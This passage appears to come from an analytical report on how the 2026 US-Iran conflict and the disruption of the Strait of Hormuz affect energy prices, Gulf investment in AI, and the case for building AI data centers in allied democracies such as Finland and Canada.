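The conflict is unresolved in early December 2026. A ceasefire in April stopped most of the fighting, and in June the two sides signed a 14-point interim accord that gave them 60 days to negotiate a permanent peace. By the end of June they were exchanging strikes again, according to MarineLink's *US, Iran Discuss Peace Deal, Restarting Shipping* (2026). The Straits Times' *US seeks free Strait of Hormuz access from Iran* (2026) reported that Trump declared the ceasefire over in July, though both countries agreed to keep talking. The United States continues to blockade Iranian ports.

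*Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (Cook, 2026) reports that Mohsen Rezaei, who heads Iran's Supreme National Security Council, threatened in late November to attack American-linked data centers in the region if the United States struck Iran again. He told CNN that this would cause the "greatest economic crisis of the century". Experts who spoke to CNN doubted it, and International Business Times UK's *Iran's Security Chief Threatens to Strike US Data Centres* (2026) adds that the Gulf states could suffer more than the United States. The numbers support the experts because, at $30 billion per gigawatt, the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE is worth about $6 billion, less than 1% of what the four biggest hyperscalers will spend on capital investments this year.

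The Strait of Hormuz is partly open but dangerous. Attackers hit 17 tankers there between November 1 and late November. International Business Times Australia's *Strait of Hormuz Still Choked as US Destroys Iranian Mine-Laying Drone* puts traffic at 6% of normal, but counts only ships that broadcast their position. Khaleej Times' *Is Strait of Hormuz open today?* (2026) reports that the US Navy assisted about 32 crossings a day in late November, compared with 138 vessels a day in 2025. The assisted crossings alone equal almost a quarter of normal traffic, so the 6% figure is probably much too low.

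### Energy prices outside the Gulf

Closing the strait cut off about a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas. Epoch AI reported that by April gas prices had risen about 70% in Europe and Asia but had stayed stable in the United States. The United States couldn't export more gas because its export terminals were already full. The war therefore made American sites more attractive relative to those in Europe and much of Asia.

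Epoch AI thought the shortage was unlikely to stop chip production. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea get 30% to 40% of their electricity from gas, but TSMC's power bill in 2024 was about $3 billion, less than 3% of its revenue. The Gulf also supplied about a third of the world's helium, which chip factories need for cooling, but chipmakers can outbid most other buyers for the remaining supply.

Data centers already running in Europe and Asia would also probably stay open. The Oxford Institute for Energy Studies estimated that a year-long closure could push European gas to $40 per million BTU. At that price, an efficient gas plant would spend about $230 on fuel per MWh. That is expensive, but still below the earlier estimate of $290 to $580 per MWh at which a typical AI cloud company would only break even. New projects are more at risk, because a company that expects high prices for years can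 build elsewhere.

### Did Gulf investment fall?

In April, Epoch AI rated Gulf capital the part of the AI supply chain most at risk from a long war. It reasoned that state funds reinvest oil and gas profits, so they would have less to invest if exports stopped. Soon after Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Iraq and Kuwait lost an estimated 6.7 million barrels a day of export capacity. At an assumed $80 a barrel, that capacity would be worth about $16 billion a month.

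Emirati investment in American developers has continued anyway. MGX joined Anthropic's May round and bought more shares at the November listing, and Emirati investors joined OpenAI's autumn round. Al Otaiba said in May that his country was "not hedging" and "doubling down" on American technology.

This is partly because Gulf oil exports recovered faster than traffic through the strait. The consultancy Rystad Energy estimates that 15 to 16 million barrels a day left the region in October, close to the prewar level, partly through pipelines that avoid the strait. *AVDD Strait of Hormuz SITREP*, a press round-up, reports that new attacks cut exports to about 13 million barrels a day in early November. The funds can also sell other assets to keep investing in AI.

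But the evidence doesn't show that total Gulf investment held up. MGX hasn't disclosed how much it paid in these rounds, and it might have invested more without the war. The war also threatened the Emirates' economy less than those of some of their neighbors. Goldman Sachs projected that a long conflict could shrink the economies of Qatar and Kuwait by up to 14% each, compared with about 5% for the Emirates and 3% for Saudi Arabia. Qatar's partnership with Brookfield is still going ahead, but future AI deals by Qatar's fund are a better test of Epoch AI's warning than MGX's deals.

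### Building in allied democracies

In June 2026 Phillips-Robins and colleagues proposed that the United States work with the Gulf but build more of the new data centers in democratic allies. Canada has hydroelectric power, the Nordic countries have cool weather and renewable energy, and Australia has plenty of sun. Spreading data centers across several countries would limit the damage from a war or a hostile government in any one of them, and would ease the local opposition that many projects face in the United States.

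The main obstacle to building data centers abroad is time. In one model, the wait from approval to first operation is 34 months in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. In June 2025, when OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, received its first chips, the European Commission had just collected 76 expressions of interest in hosting large AI sites. A year later, no construction had begun under its program. Europe's publicly known major AI data centers together seem to have less computing power than Amazon's New Carlisle campus.

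Power costs are another obstacle and contributed to OpenAI's decision to pause its planned Stargate UK project. This is in some tension with the model, in which delay matters more than the price of electricity. But the model tests a doubling of the American price, and some countries' prices are higher than that. At three times the American price, the same method would give a loss of about $880 million for a 100 MW site, more than the loss from a delay of a year and a half. A country with expensive electricity could speed up its permits and still lose projects. The war has made this problem worse for allies that import gas.

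Phillips-Robins and his colleagues want governments to focus on the delays. Britain hopes its new AI Growth Zones will speed up grid connections by as much as five years. France has identified a dozen sites where land permits are already in place and four more near power stations. If India could cut a year from its usual schedule, it would rise from fifth to second in the ranking.

Finland and Canada look like the best early candidates. In the model, either would overtake the United States if American projects took a year longer, and neither depends on gas shipments through Hormuz. But Finland still has transmission bottlenecks, and its grid is too small to support many gigawatt campuses.

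Gulf money could pay for some of these sites. France and the Emirates are already planning a joint AI data center in France that will cost more than $30 billion, with backing from the Abu Dhabi investor MGX. MGX couldn't seize computers in France, and Iranian drones are much less likely to reach them. But even with the site in France, MGX would still have influence as an investor.
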